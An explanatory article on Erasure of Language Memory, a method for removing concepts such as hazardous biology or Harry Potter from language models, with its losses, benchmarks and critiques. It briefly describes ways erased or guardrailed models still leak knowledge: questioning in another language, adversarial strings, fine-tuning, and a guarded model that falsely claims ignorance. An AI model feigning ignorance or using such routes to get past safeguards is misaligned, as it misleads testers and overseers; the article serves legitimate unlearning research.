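# Erasure of Language Memory (ELM): removing a concept from a language model

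## Erasing a whole concept, and three criteria for success

Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) is a method for erasing a trained language model's knowledge of a whole subject, such as dangerous biology or the Harry Potter books. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) proposed ELM along with three criteria for judging whether an erasure has worked. The four authors are from Northeastern University, and one of them, Samuel Marks, also works at the AI company Anthropic. It is still unclear whether ELM and competing methods remove the knowledge from the model or only keep it from appearing in the model's output.

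A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous amount of text, and it picks up whatever that text contains. Its developer may later want to remove some of what it learned. On the project's web page, Gandikota and colleagues mention copyrighted books, personal information, dangerous know-how and sources of bias. Retraining from scratch on cleaned-up text would be the straightforward fix, but it takes a lot of computation. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) report that the original training of Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta, took more than 184,000 hours of processor time, while their edit to the finished model took about one hour.

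Machine unlearning, the removal of things from trained models, began with privacy. When someone asks a company to delete their records, the company also has to remove the influence of those records from its models. At least in principle, the target is clearly defined as the model that training would have produced without those records. Concept erasure has no such list of records. A model learns virology from textbooks, abstracts, news stories and forum posts, and nobody can identify every document that contributed. The developer instead supplies a sample of text on the subject, called the forget set, and hopes that the erasure extends to everything else the model knows about it. A second collection, the retain set, contains text on which the model's behaviour should stay the same.

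Concept erasure also differs from training a model to refuse. A model trained to refuse declines to explain how to culture a pathogen, but it still can, and a clever prompt (a jailbreak) may get it to do so. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, point to evidence that safety training acts through a small share of a model's weights and leaves the harmful abilities in place, so that a little further training (fine-tuning) restores access to them. An erased model should be unable to provide the explanation even after a successful jailbreak. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) make this case for erasure in *The WMDP Benchmark*, but acknowledge that defenders also need some of the erased knowledge, such as how computer attacks work. They suggest that a company could serve the erased model to the public and keep the original for vetted users such as security professionals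 and virologists.

### Innocence, seamlessness and specificity

Trying to erase a concept from a language model can easily ruin the model or leave the concept intact. The three criteria are meant to detect both failures.

Innocence is the complete removal of the knowledge, with no trace left in the model's answers or its activations (the numbers its layers compute while processing text). Gandikota and colleagues check the answers with multiple-choice questions and the activations with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict the right answer from a layer's activations.

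Seamlessness concerns what the model writes when a prompt brings up the erased subject. The text should stay fluent and fit the prompt, much like text from a model that was never trained on the subject. To measure this, a second, unrelated model scores how unpredictable the erased model's text is. This score is called reverse perplexity, and a low value is taken as a sign of fluency. However, fluent text about the wrong subject can also score well.

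Specificity means that everything outside the subject survives. The authors test it with standard benchmarks of general knowledge and conversation.

The three criteria need to be judged together, because scrambling a model's weights would achieve innocence, and leaving the model unchanged would achieve seamlessness and specificity. Seamlessness matters even when the aim is to keep weapons knowledge away from people, because a model that produces gibberish on certain topics reveals what its developer removed and can't help people with harmless questions about related topics.

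Harry Potter is a good test case because many models know the books well. Eldan and Russinovich, both at Microsoft, released an edited Llama-2 called WhoIsHarryPotter. When asked who Harry Potter is, the model described a British actor, writer and director, and it named a talking cat and a dragon as his two best friends. Its answers are fluent and its scores on common reasoning benchmarks fell only slightly, so it does well on seamlessness and specificity.

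It does worse on innocence. Eldan and Russinovich themselves found a few leaks. When asked for famous fictional schools, the model listed Hogwarts, though it credited the school to a "Harry Hex" series. It also correctly gave the insult that wizards in the books use for people with non-magical parents. Eldan and Russinovich judged that such leaks revealed no more than an encyclopedia entry would, but warned that their prompts might miss knowledge that a more determined questioner could extract. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) describes a model that had apparently unlearned Harry Potter but still produced facts about Dumbledore and Snape when questioned in Russian.

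A model's answers can also mislead in a cruder way. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) studies simple guardrails, such as instructions and filters, that don't change a model's weights. With one of these in place, a Llama-2 chat model giggled nervously when asked about Hermione's time-travel device and said it had never heard of such a thing, though it still had all its knowledge of the books. A tester who saw only the replies might have called the model innocent, so the criterion covers activations as well.

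### What WMDP and MMLU measure

The usual test for dangerous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, which Li and colleagues built for more than $200,000. It has 3,668 four-option questions on biology, computer security and chemistry, so random guessing would score 25%. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The test is a proxy because a public list of questions about how to build a weapon would itself be dangerous. Its questions instead cover knowledge that comes before the hazardous material, is closely related to it or forms one component of it.

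Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge a malicious user would need. A high score is less conclusive, because the model may know the separate facts but be unable to combine them into a working plan. The inference from a low score is reasonable for an ordinary model, but weaker for a model edited to lower its score.

This is because the test software compares the scores that the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D as the next token and takes the highest as the answer, ignoring any text the model writes. The test can therefore detect knowledge even when the model's written answers convincingly suggest it has none. But with a score of 25%, the knowledge may be gone, or it may be intact and the edit may only have stopped the model from using it to pick the right letter.

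Li and colleagues accept that a model's answers alone cannot show whether the knowledge is gone, so they also train a probe on half of the questions and test it on the other half. A probe that finds nothing is better evidence of erasure than a low score, but it is not proof, because these probes are linear and can detect only information that the activations encode in a fairly simple form.

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is an older multiple-choice test that covers dozens of school, university and professional subjects. Erasure researchers use it to measure specificity, so a successful erasure should barely change the score. But an average over so many subjects can hide damage to those close to the target. When Li and colleagues used their own method to erase knowledge of biological and computer hazards, the overall MMLU score held up, as did the scores for college biology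 and college computer science, but scores fell steeply in virology and computer security, the two subjects nearest to the hazards.

Both tests are still in use. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) reports results on WMDP and MMLU and compares its method with the one Li and colleagues published in 2024.

### The methods ELM set out to beat

Gandikota and colleagues compared ELM with three methods from 2023 and 2024.

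WhoIsHarryPotter, the oldest, grew out of a problem with the most obvious approach, which is to penalise the model whenever it predicts the text of the books correctly. Most words in a novel have nothing to do with its plot. If Harry introduces himself with "my name is", the penalty damages the model's grasp of that phrase along with its memory of Harry. Eldan and Russinovich therefore looked for what a model that had never seen the books would predict at each point. They trained a copy of the model further on the books and noted which tokens became more likely. They then lowered the scores of those tokens in the original model's predictions:

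$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{baseline}} - \alpha\,\text{ReLU}(v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{baseline}})$$

Here each $v$ is a list of scores for every possible next token, "reinforced" refers to the further-trained copy, $\alpha$ sets the strength, and ReLU turns negative differences into zero. They also used OpenAI's GPT-4 to help compile about 1,500 names and phrases from the books with generic substitutes, such as "Skyball" for Quidditch. In the full method, the baseline scores come from running the original model on the text with these substitutions. They then fine-tuned the model to make the generic predictions when given the real text. Gandikota and colleagues consider this a set of heuristics for altering training data, and they say it fails on innocence because the model, though it writes fluently, can still answer many multiple-choice questions about the books.

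Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) is the method that Li and colleagues published together with WMDP, in a paper that also has Samuel Marks among its many authors. It works on activations instead of predictions. The researchers draw a random direction $\mathbf{u}$ once and keep it fixed. They then train the model so that, at one chosen layer, its activations on forget-set text move towards a scaled-up version of that direction:

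$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t} \lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u} \rVert^2\right]$$

$M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ stands for the activations at token $t$, $L$ for the number of tokens in the text, and $c$ for the scale. Later layers have trouble processing these oversized activations. A second term keeps the activations on retain-set text close to their original values, and the training changes only three layers. Gandikota and colleagues object that the method doesn't specify what the model should write instead, and in practice it often writes gibberish, so RMU fails on seamlessness. The inventors of RMU recovered almost nothing with their probes, but they conceded that because the edit changes so few layers, RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

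Representation Noising, or RepNoise, had another purpose. Rosati and colleagues imagined an attacker who already holds a model's weights and fine-tunes the model on harmful examples, and they wanted to make that fine-tuning slow and costly. Their training objective has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \ell_{\text{stability}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}} - \beta\,\ell_{\text{ascent}}$$

The stability term preserves performance on harmless text. The ascent term, which is subtracted, makes the model worse at predicting harmful text. The noise term pushes the activations on harmful text towards random noise at each layer, leaving little structure for a later attacker to build on. When Gandikota and colleagues applied RepNoise to the WMDP subjects, they could still recover part of the knowledge from the model with probes, especially in computer security. This result counts against RepNoise on the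 innocence criterion, though the comparison is a little unfair because Rosati and colleagues designed the method to resist fine-tuning. Gandikota and colleagues had to adapt the code to the new task and search for workable settings themselves.

### From the first version to the published paper

The first version of *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* appeared online on 3 October 2024. It opens with the three criteria and presents ELM as a method built to meet them. Gandikota and colleagues revised the paper in March and July 2025 and published it at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning conference.

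The July 2025 version adds two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters. It also adds robustness as a fourth criterion, meaning that the erased knowledge should stay hidden when an attacker uses an automated search to find a string of characters that draws it out. The first version reported such attacks but did not list robustness as a criterion.

The July version also changes the start of the argument, opening with the observation that a language model can classify text rather than with the criteria. The model can estimate whether a passage reads more like the work of a bioweapons expert or of a novice, and ELM uses that estimate as its training signal.

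## How ELM retrains a model

A language model's probabilities can be used to classify a text as well as to continue it. For example, a researcher can put "You are an expert in bioweapons" in front of a passage and multiply the probabilities that the model assigns to the passage's tokens, then do the same with "You are a novice in bioweapons". If the passage is more probable after the first prefix, the model has in effect classified it as an expert's writing.

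Bayes' rule makes this exact. Let $X$ be the passage, $c_-$ the expert prefix and $c_+$ the novice prefix. The odds that the passage belongs with the novice rather than the expert are

$$\frac{P(c_+ \mid X)}{P(c_- \mid X)} = \frac{P(X \mid c_+)}{P(X \mid c_-)} \cdot \frac{P(c_+)}{P(c_-)}$$

The last fraction gives the odds before anyone has seen the passage. It is the same for every passage, so only the first fraction helps tell passages apart. The original model supplies that fraction's numerator and denominator, so nobody has to train a separate classifier or label any text as expert or novice.

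ELM uses these odds to define how the erased model should write. The aim is a model that behaves like the original, except that expert-sounding text on the subject becomes less likely and novice-sounding text more likely. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* therefore multiplies the original probability by the ratio, raised to a power:

$$P^{\text{erased}}(X) \propto P(X)\left(\frac{P(X \mid c_+)}{P(X \mid c_-)}\right)^{\eta}$$

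The symbol $\propto$ means that the results must be divided by their total so that they add up to 1. This division cancels the constant fraction from Bayes' rule. The exponent $\eta$ (eta) sets the strength of the erasure, and when it is zero, the target is the original model.

*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) describes the two prefixes as implicit class labels. The prefixes need not be "expert" and "novice" in the same subject. On the project's web page, Gandikota and colleagues also suggest pairing "expert in bioweapons" with "expert in biology", which would steer the model towards a safe related field instead of towards ignorance.

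### A worked example

Training applies the formula to one token at a time. The example below assumes that only three tokens can follow the unfinished sentence "The protein on the surface of the virus attaches to the host's", and all its probabilities are invented.

| Next token | Original | After novice prefix | After expert prefix | Novice ÷ expert | Target, $\eta = 1$ | Target, $\eta = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
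| receptor | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.375 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| cell | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 2.67 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| body | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6 | 0.37 | 0.62 |

For $\eta = 1$, multiplying each original probability by its ratio gives 0.225, 0.8 and 0.6. Dividing these by their sum, 1.625, gives the target probabilities. The technical word, which was the most probable under the original model, drops from 0.60 to 0.14, and "cell" becomes the most probable. For $\eta = 2$, the ratios are squared before multiplying, and the vaguest word becomes the most probable.

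Each ratio is the factor by which that token multiplies the odds that a novice, rather than an expert, is writing. "Body" raises those odds sixfold, while "receptor" cuts them to three-eighths of their previous value.

Gandikota and colleagues chose $\eta = 500$, far larger than any value in the table. If the training applies the exponent exactly as written in the formula, the original probabilities have almost no effect. A token whose ratio is just 1% higher than another's has its relative weight multiplied by about 145, because $1.01^{500} \approx 145$. In the example, "body" would outweigh "cell" by a factor of more than $10^{175}$. A fourth token with an original probability of one in a million would outweigh all three if its ratio were 7.

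A real model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, most of which make no sense in any given sentence, and the ratio between two tiny probabilities can easily be large. Judging from the formula, the target would then put nearly all its weight on the token with the highest ratio, whether or not it made sense. Such a target is a clear guide to what the model should avoid but a poor guide to what it should write instead.

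The settings used in *CRISP* (2025), which presents a rival erasure method, fit this reading. *CRISP* tuned ELM on two models, trying values of $\eta$ from 500 to 10,000, and on Llama-3.1-8B chose 800 for biology and 10,000 for computer security. Such a wide spread is less surprising if the target has already collapsed onto a single token and barely changes in that range. The setting does matter at lower values, where Gandikota and colleagues found that reducing $\eta$ weakened the erasure but also did less damage to general benchmark scores.

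### Where the idea came from

The formula comes from image generation. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step, guided by a text prompt. In classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans introduced in 2022, the model predicts the noise twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without. The difference between the two predictions shows how to change the picture to fit the prompt better, and the software exaggerates that difference. *Concept Unlearning by Modeling Key Steps of Diffusion Process* (2025) explains that the difference approximates the gradient of an implicit classifier, the direction in which the probability of the prompt, given the picture, rises fastest.

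Moving the other way makes the picture fit the prompt less. Gandikota, Materzynska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, turned this into a method of erasure. They used the reversed guidance as a teacher and fine-tuned the image model to imitate it, so that the finished model avoided the concept without any guidance at all. They needed only the name of the artistic style or other visual concept. With $\epsilon(z)$ for the noise prediction without a prompt and $\epsilon(z, c)$ for the prediction with the concept as prompt, the target is

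$$\epsilon(z) - \big(\epsilon(z, c) - \epsilon(z)\big)$$

The ELM paper first presents the language version in almost the same form, with a single prefix $c$. It multiplies $P(X)$ by $(P(X \mid c)/P(X))^{\eta}$, and a negative $\eta$ makes the concept less likely. With $\eta = -1$, taking logarithms gives $\log P(X) - (\log P(X \mid c) - \log P(X))$, which has the same structure as the image target. The full method compares the unwanted prefix with a second prefix instead of with no prefix, so the model also has something to move towards.

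The image work used a guidance scale of 1, while ELM trains the text model towards a target 500 times as strong as the basic formula. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, since the first multiplies noise predictions and the second multiplies log-probabilities, but a text model trained towards such a strong target needs extra help to stay coherent.

### The three losses

ELM trains the model on a weighted sum of three losses, each a number that training tries to make small:

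$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{erase}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} + \lambda_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{fluency}}$$

ELM's three loss terms correspond roughly to innocence, specificity and seamlessness. All three use cross-entropy (CE), a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities matches another. In the formulas, $\theta$ stands for the original model's weights, which stay fixed, and $\theta^*$ for those of the model being trained.

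The erase loss works on the forget set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{erase}} = \mathbb{E}_{X \in \mathcal{D}_{\text{erase}}}\, \text{CE}\big(P_{\theta^*}(X),\, P_\theta^{\text{erased}}(X)\big)$$

The original model computes probabilities for each passage without a prefix and with each of the two prefixes, and the formula combines them into the target. The model being retrained receives the passage without a prefix and is trained to match that target. Gandikota and colleagues used 5,000 passages for biology, 1,000 for computer security and 3,000 from the Harry Potter novels, each at most 700 characters long.

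Producing this target requires the original model's knowledge of the subject. The new model can learn to avoid expert writing only if the original model can distinguish it from novice writing.

The retain loss is simpler:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{X \in \mathcal{D}_{\text{retain}}}\, \text{CE}\big(P_{\theta^*}(X),\, P_\theta(X)\big)$$

A loss term trains the new model to match the original's predictions on the retain set. Knowledge in a language model is entangled, so an edit aimed at dangerous virology also disturbs ordinary biology. The loss counteracts this damage where the retain set covers the affected knowledge.

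The fluency loss takes more work because ELM must first generate the training text. It starts with a prompt from the forget set and adds a paraphrase of a stock reply, which says that the concept is harmful and the conversation should turn to something more fun. The original model then continues the text, with the erasing formula adjusting its choice of each token. The formula treats the tokens already generated as ordinary context, not as more harmful text to steer away from, which keeps the continuation coherent as it grows.

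The new model then reads the whole sequence and learns to predict the generated part:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fluency}} = \mathbb{E}_{X_p \in \mathcal{D}_{\text{erase}}} \left[\sum_{t=2}^{T} \text{CE}\big(P_{\theta^*}(x_t \mid X_p, x_{1:t-1}),\, P_\theta^{\text{erased}}(x_t \mid X_p, x_{1:t-1})\big)\right]$$

Here $X_p$ is the prompt and $x_1, \ldots, x_T$ are the tokens generated after it. The loss covers only the generated tokens, which Gandikota and colleagues say protects the model's general knowledge while changing how it responds to the erased subject. A more basic reason to leave out the prompt is that ordinary training on its tokens would teach the model to write the hazardous text that the erase loss is meant to remove.

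The stock reply fits poorly with the goal of a model that never encountered the subject, because nothing would lead such a model to label a question about viruses harmful. Asked how two families of viruses differ in their genomes and what this means for vaccine development, an ELM model produced rambling text about alpha dominance and the line "This sounds too dangerous to pursue, let's talk about alpha dogs". To respond this way, the model must still recognise the kind of subject it is being asked about. Gandikota and colleagues describe the behaviour as optional, since a developer can change the stock reply.

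All three losses compare output probabilities. None measures the model's activations or whether information is still stored in the weights, so training can succeed through any internal change that produces the right outputs, whether or not that change destroys the knowledge.

### Low-rank adapters

ELM also limits how much of the model can change. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way of fine-tuning large models cheaply. A model's layers consist mostly of large tables of numbers called weight matrices. LoRA freezes each original matrix $W_0$ and learns a correction made from two thin matrices:

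$$W = W_0 + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r},\ A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times k}$$

The number $r$ is the rank. A square matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 4, $B$ and $A$ together have 32,768, about 0.2% as many. The correction can still change every entry of the large matrix, but every row of the correction is a combination of the same four rows.

*BLADE* (2026), which describes another erasure method that uses LoRA, gives two reasons for using it. The first is that the narrow correction can't express large, sprawling changes, which keeps the weights from drifting disastrously even under aggressive training to forget. The second is that switching the adapters off restores the original model. This lets a developer undo an erasure, but a developer who wants to keep the knowledge from the public must fold the correction into the weights before releasing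 them.

Gandikota and colleagues tested different ranks, layers and values of $\eta$ on Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Earlier layers worked better than later ones, which agrees with previous research that located much of a model's factual knowledge in its early and middle layers. Layers 4 to 7 gave the best balance between erasure and general ability. The rank made no clear difference, so they chose a low rank of 4. Adapters of this rank on all the main matrices of four layers have about 1.3 million trainable parameters, less than 0.02% of the model's total.

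The file released for this model, Bau Lab's *elm-zephyr-7b-beta*, is 5.25 megabytes, about what these settings would produce. The corresponding file for Llama 3 8B, *elm-Meta-Llama-3-8B*, is 336 megabytes, 64 times as large, although the two models have layers of similar size. The paper says that all later experiments used the Zephyr settings, but the file size suggests a far larger edit to the Llama model, with a higher rank, more layers or both.

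Other groups' versions of ELM vary too. *CRISP* tested ranks from 4 to 16. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) and *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) both used rank 64, and the latter weighted erasing six times as heavily as retaining. One paper's "ELM" result can therefore come from a much heavier edit than another's.

The small size of the Zephyr edit gives some reason to suspect that ELM suppresses knowledge rather than removes it. Most layers keep their original weights, so any knowledge of virology stored in them is still there. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the model might be unable to use facts it can no longer look up. Experiments are needed to test how easily someone could restore the lookup.

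When Gandikota and colleagues tested intermediate versions of the model during training, its knowledge of the erased subject dropped suddenly about halfway through and then declined slowly. Biology took longer to erase than computer security, possibly because the model initially contained more knowledge of it.

### Taking the method apart

Gandikota and colleagues retrained Zephyr-7B with one loss removed or replaced with random material to find out what each loss contributes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on WMDP and MMLU, where guessing scores 25%. MT-Bench is a conversation test that another AI model grades out of 10, and R-PPL is reverse perplexity, where lower is better.

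| Version | WMDP biology | WMDP computer security | MMLU | MT-Bench | R-PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.4 | 44.3 | 58.5 | 7.3 | 6.0 |
| Full ELM | 29.7 | 27.2 | 56.6 | 7.1 | 10.9 |
| No erase loss | 64.8 | 42.7 | 58.0 | 6.9 | 2.7 |
| No retain loss | 24.3 | 25.8 | 23.6 | 1.2 | 22.0 |
| No fluency loss | 27.6 | 26.4 | 55.7 | 6.6 | 29.8 |
| Random erase target | 57.9 | 28.7 | 57.8 | 7.0 | 10.9 |
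| Random fluency text | 29.8 | 30.0 | 56.6 | 6.6 | 13.1 |

Without the erase loss, training doesn't remove the model's knowledge of the concept. Without the retain loss, the model does no better than guessing on WMDP, but the damage extends beyond the erased concept: its MMLU score also falls to 23.6, and its ability to hold a conversation collapses.

Replacing ELM's erase target with random values is the most informative test of the expert-and-novice idea. In biology, random values barely lower the score, so ELM's erasure there depends on the comparison between prefixes. In computer security, random values lower the score to 28.7, almost as low as ELM does. The original model was weaker in that subject, and apparently almost any disturbance was enough to push it close to guessing, so the low score there is much weaker evidence for ELM's particular target. The random version also wrote incoherent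 text in the sample that Gandikota and colleagues print, though its R-PPL equals ELM's.

Removing the fluency loss erases slightly more but raises R-PPL to 29.8. In the printed sample, the model answers the question about virus genomes with rows of dots. Training on random Wikipedia passages brings R-PPL down to 13.1, not far from the full method, so most of the improvement seems to come from training on coherent text of any kind. The generated text adds some connection to the prompt, whereas the model trained on Wikipedia passages answered the same question by declining to discuss abortion.

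## The authors' tests on hazardous knowledge and Harry Potter

Gandikota and colleagues tested ELM on seven open models. They used six, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to test erasing the biology and computer-security knowledge that WMDP covers, and the seventh, Llama-2-7B Chat, to test erasing knowledge of Harry Potter. For comparison, they applied RMU and RepNoise to the four smallest of those six, and RMU and WhoIsHarryPotter to Llama-2-7B Chat.

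### Scores before and after erasure

The table shows four of the six WMDP models. The first three columns of numbers are percentages of correct answers, and a lower R-PPL is better.

| Model | Version | WMDP biology | WMDP computer security | MMLU | R-PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 64.4 | 44.3 | 58.5 | 6.0 |
| | RMU | 30.5 | 27.3 | 57.5 | 24.8 |
| | RepNoise | 29.7 | 37.7 | 53.3 | 25.0 |
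| | ELM | 29.7 | 27.2 | 56.6 | 10.9 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | Original | 71.3 | 46.7 | 63.7 | 3.6 |
| | RMU | 46.2 | 31.9 | 56.5 | 3.0 |
| | RepNoise | 59.9 | 44.1 | 60.1 | 3.5 |
| | ELM | 32.2 | 27.2 | 61.6 | 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Original | 82.7 | 61.8 | 80.8 | 3.2 |
| | ELM | 33.1 | 27.1 | 78.4 | 4.8 |
| Llama3-70B | Original | 82.4 | 54.8 | 77.7 | 2.8 |
| | ELM | 33.7 | 28.2 | 75.2 | 4.8 |

On Zephyr-7B, ELM cut both WMDP scores to below 30%, while MMLU fell by only 1.9 points. The larger models started with much higher biology scores, and ELM brought them almost as low. ELM also worked on Mistral-7B and the plain version of Llama3-8B, but their MMLU scores fell by 4.3 and 4.9 points.

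*Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* calls these results near-random in its abstract. That is fair for computer security, but less so for biology. The biology part of WMDP has well over a thousand questions, so a model that only guessed would almost never score as high as 29.7%, and the two largest models still score above 33%. ELM left about 12% of the original model's lead over guessing on Zephyr, 14% on Qwen and 15% on Llama3-70B.

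Some of this remainder may come from clues in the answer options rather than knowledge of the subject. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examined 21 computer-security questions on which an attack had raised an unlearned model's accuracy, and found that the longest option was correct 52% of the time. A model that knew nothing about the subject could gain a few points by picking the longest or most specific answer. The sample is tiny and doesn't include biology, where ELM's scores are furthest above chance, so it doesn't show how much of the remainder comes from such clues.

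The fairest comparison with RMU is on Zephyr, because Gandikota and colleagues used the edited model that Li and colleagues had released. The two methods scored almost the same on WMDP, and RMU lowered the MMLU score slightly less than ELM did. ELM's advantage over RMU on this model is therefore almost entirely in R-PPL.

On the other models, Gandikota and colleagues had to tune RMU themselves, and their search seems to have been too narrow. They apparently tried learning rates (the size of each training step) of 0.000005, 0.0005 and 0.005, but not 0.00005, which worked best for RMU in their own Harry Potter test. They also kept the scale of RMU's random direction at 6.5 throughout, though the right scale probably depends on the size of a model's activations. On Mistral-7B, they meant to choose the run with the lowest WMDP scores that didn't completely destroy the model's MMLU score, but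 the run they report scores 27.1 on MMLU, barely above guessing.

The authors' tables also give inconsistent scores for RMU on Llama3-8B-Instruct. One has the WMDP scores shown above, and another has 66.8 and 45.8 with the same MMLU and R-PPL. ELM erases far more in either case, but these numbers are weak evidence of what a well-tuned RMU could do. The results clearly show that ELM works on the two largest models, but the authors report no baselines for them, so we can't tell whether it works better than the alternatives at that size.

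### Damage to nearby knowledge

Gandikota and colleagues also tested models on the MMLU subjects closest to the erased ones, where scores should not drop. ELM and RMU lowered these scores by similar amounts. The October 2024 version of *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge* calls the loss noticeable in its limitations section, and the July 2025 version calls it slight. Both versions say the loss will probably be hardest to avoid where concepts are deeply interconnected.

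On topics far from the erased concept, the printed samples look mostly normal. An ELM model gives a usable chocolate cake recipe and sensible advice on teaching a biology class. It names both moons of Mars correctly, but says Phobos is 9,376 miles from the planet's surface and, two sentences later, that it orbits at 3,700 miles. The original model gives the distance as 9,377 kilometres, so the erased model seems to have mixed up the units. Ordinary models also make such mistakes, and one sample can't show that the erasure caused this error.

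### What reverse perplexity misses

For R-PPL, Gandikota and colleagues use Llama 3.1 8B as the judge of the edited model's text, because a damaged model might find its own gibberish perfectly predictable. For a text of $T$ tokens, the score is

$$\text{R-PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_{\text{judge}}(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1})\right)$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. A score of 10.9 means that the judge was, on average, about as unsure of the next token as if it had to choose among 11 equally likely ones.

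Repetitive text can get a good R-PPL score because it is easy to predict. Suppose the judge assigns a probability of 1 in 50 to each of the first ten tokens of a passage. The passage then repeats itself for another 90 tokens, and the judge assigns each of those a probability of 95%. The passage's R-PPL would be about 1.5, better than any score in the table.

The authors saw something similar in their own experiments when they trained one version of ELM with random values as its erase target and random Wikipedia text in place of the generated fluency text. It scored 9.54, slightly better than full ELM's 11.0 in the same comparison. The printed answer from this version is a single meaningless word repeated with rising numbers.

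Other researchers have found the same problem. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) used the same judge model to score text from models with altered activations, and found that the scores did not match the text's coherence. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, had already shown that repetition lowers perplexity, that short texts tend to score worse than long ones and that punctuation can change the result considerably. In a small set of samples in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a repetitive text and a very simple one had the lowest perplexities, and a well-formed text that used the word "carrot" in an unusual way had the highest.

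The R-PPL scores in the ELM results are also odd. The unedited Llama3-8B scores 9.1, while the versions edited with RMU, ELM and RepNoise score between 4.1 and 4.9. It is hard to believe that all three methods made the model more fluent on the subjects they were erasing. When Gandikota and colleagues varied the weight of the retain loss on this model between 0.5 and 2, R-PPL ranged from 7.9 to 10.7 for no obvious reason, while MMLU barely changed, so a difference of two or three points in R-PPL probably means very little.

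The paper nevertheless says that ELM writes more fluently than RMU and RepNoise. This is believable on Zephyr and Mistral-7B, where the gaps are wide, and the printed RMU sample is gibberish. But on Llama3-8B-Instruct both rivals have better R-PPL scores than ELM (lower is better), with RMU at 3.0 and ELM at 7.4. Those better scores don't count for much, because both rivals left a good deal of the biology knowledge in place, and a model that still knows a subject can easily write fluently about it. Removing the fluency loss from ELM's training hardly changed the score on the two largest models. R-PPL rose from 4.8 to 5.1 on Qwen and fell from 4.8 to 4.3 on Llama3-70B.

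The printed answers are a better guide to seamlessness than the score. Given a prompt about a protein from a cancer-linked virus, an ELM model generates a suggestion of something more fun, then text about computer viruses and finally a video game. The text twice mentions a "novice", apparently an echo of the prefix used in training. The response to another medical question is a monologue about herpes and self-help groups. The sentences are mostly grammatical but don't answer the questions. Gandikota and colleagues acknowledge that the text sometimes lacks coherence, and suggest that their change to the probabilities may be too aggressive.

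One reply is also a problem for innocence. It answers a harmless question about Metasploit, a common tool for testing computer security, with talk of "Changing the subject from this hazardous topic to a more pleasant conversation". It then brings up Ruby, the programming language behind Metasploit, though the question didn't mention it. The leak is trivial, but a model that knew nothing about the tool would be unlikely to make the connection. By announcing a change of topic, the reply also draws attention to the erasure, which the authors' definition of seamlessness rules out.

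### Harry Potter

For the Harry Potter test, Gandikota and colleagues took an existing set of two-option questions about the books and expanded it to four options.

| Version of Llama-2-7B Chat | Harry Potter questions | R-PPL | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.4 | 3.6 | 47.0 |
| WhoIsHarryPotter | 58.6 | 3.4 | 43.1 |
| RMU | 51.0 | 3.7 | 44.2 |
| ELM | 38.3 | 3.4 | 45.3 |

ELM removed the most knowledge of the books and did the least damage to MMLU scores. But it erased the books much less thoroughly than biology. The model kept about a third of its original lead over guessing, compared with 12% for biology on Zephyr. The books may be harder to erase because the web is full of summaries, reviews and fan fiction about them, while the forget set contained only passages from the novels. Part of the score could also come from questions that are easy to guess.

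The result for WhoIsHarryPotter is damaging, because Gandikota and colleagues tested the model that the method's inventors released, and it kept about four-fifths of its advantage over guessing. The comparison with RMU is weaker evidence. They trained RMU on a different copy of the books because RMU did much worse with the copy they used for ELM, and they concede that a more thorough search for settings might improve RMU's results.

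### Probes and activations

Gandikota and colleagues trained linear probes at each layer of Zephyr-7B to pick the right answer to WMDP questions. This test is more demanding than the one in *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024), which applies a similar probe only to the model's final output scores. After ELM, the probes' accuracy stayed close to 25% at every layer in both subjects. The same was true after RMU, so this test doesn't distinguish ELM from RMU.

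ELM changed only layers 4 to 7 of Zephyr, so the activations before layer 4 must be the same as in the original model, and low probe accuracy there is not evidence of erasure. From layer 4 onwards, the low accuracy suggests that the model no longer computes the answer in a form that a linear probe can read. But if ELM only stopped the model from looking up a fact, the probe would find nothing even though the weights still stored the fact.

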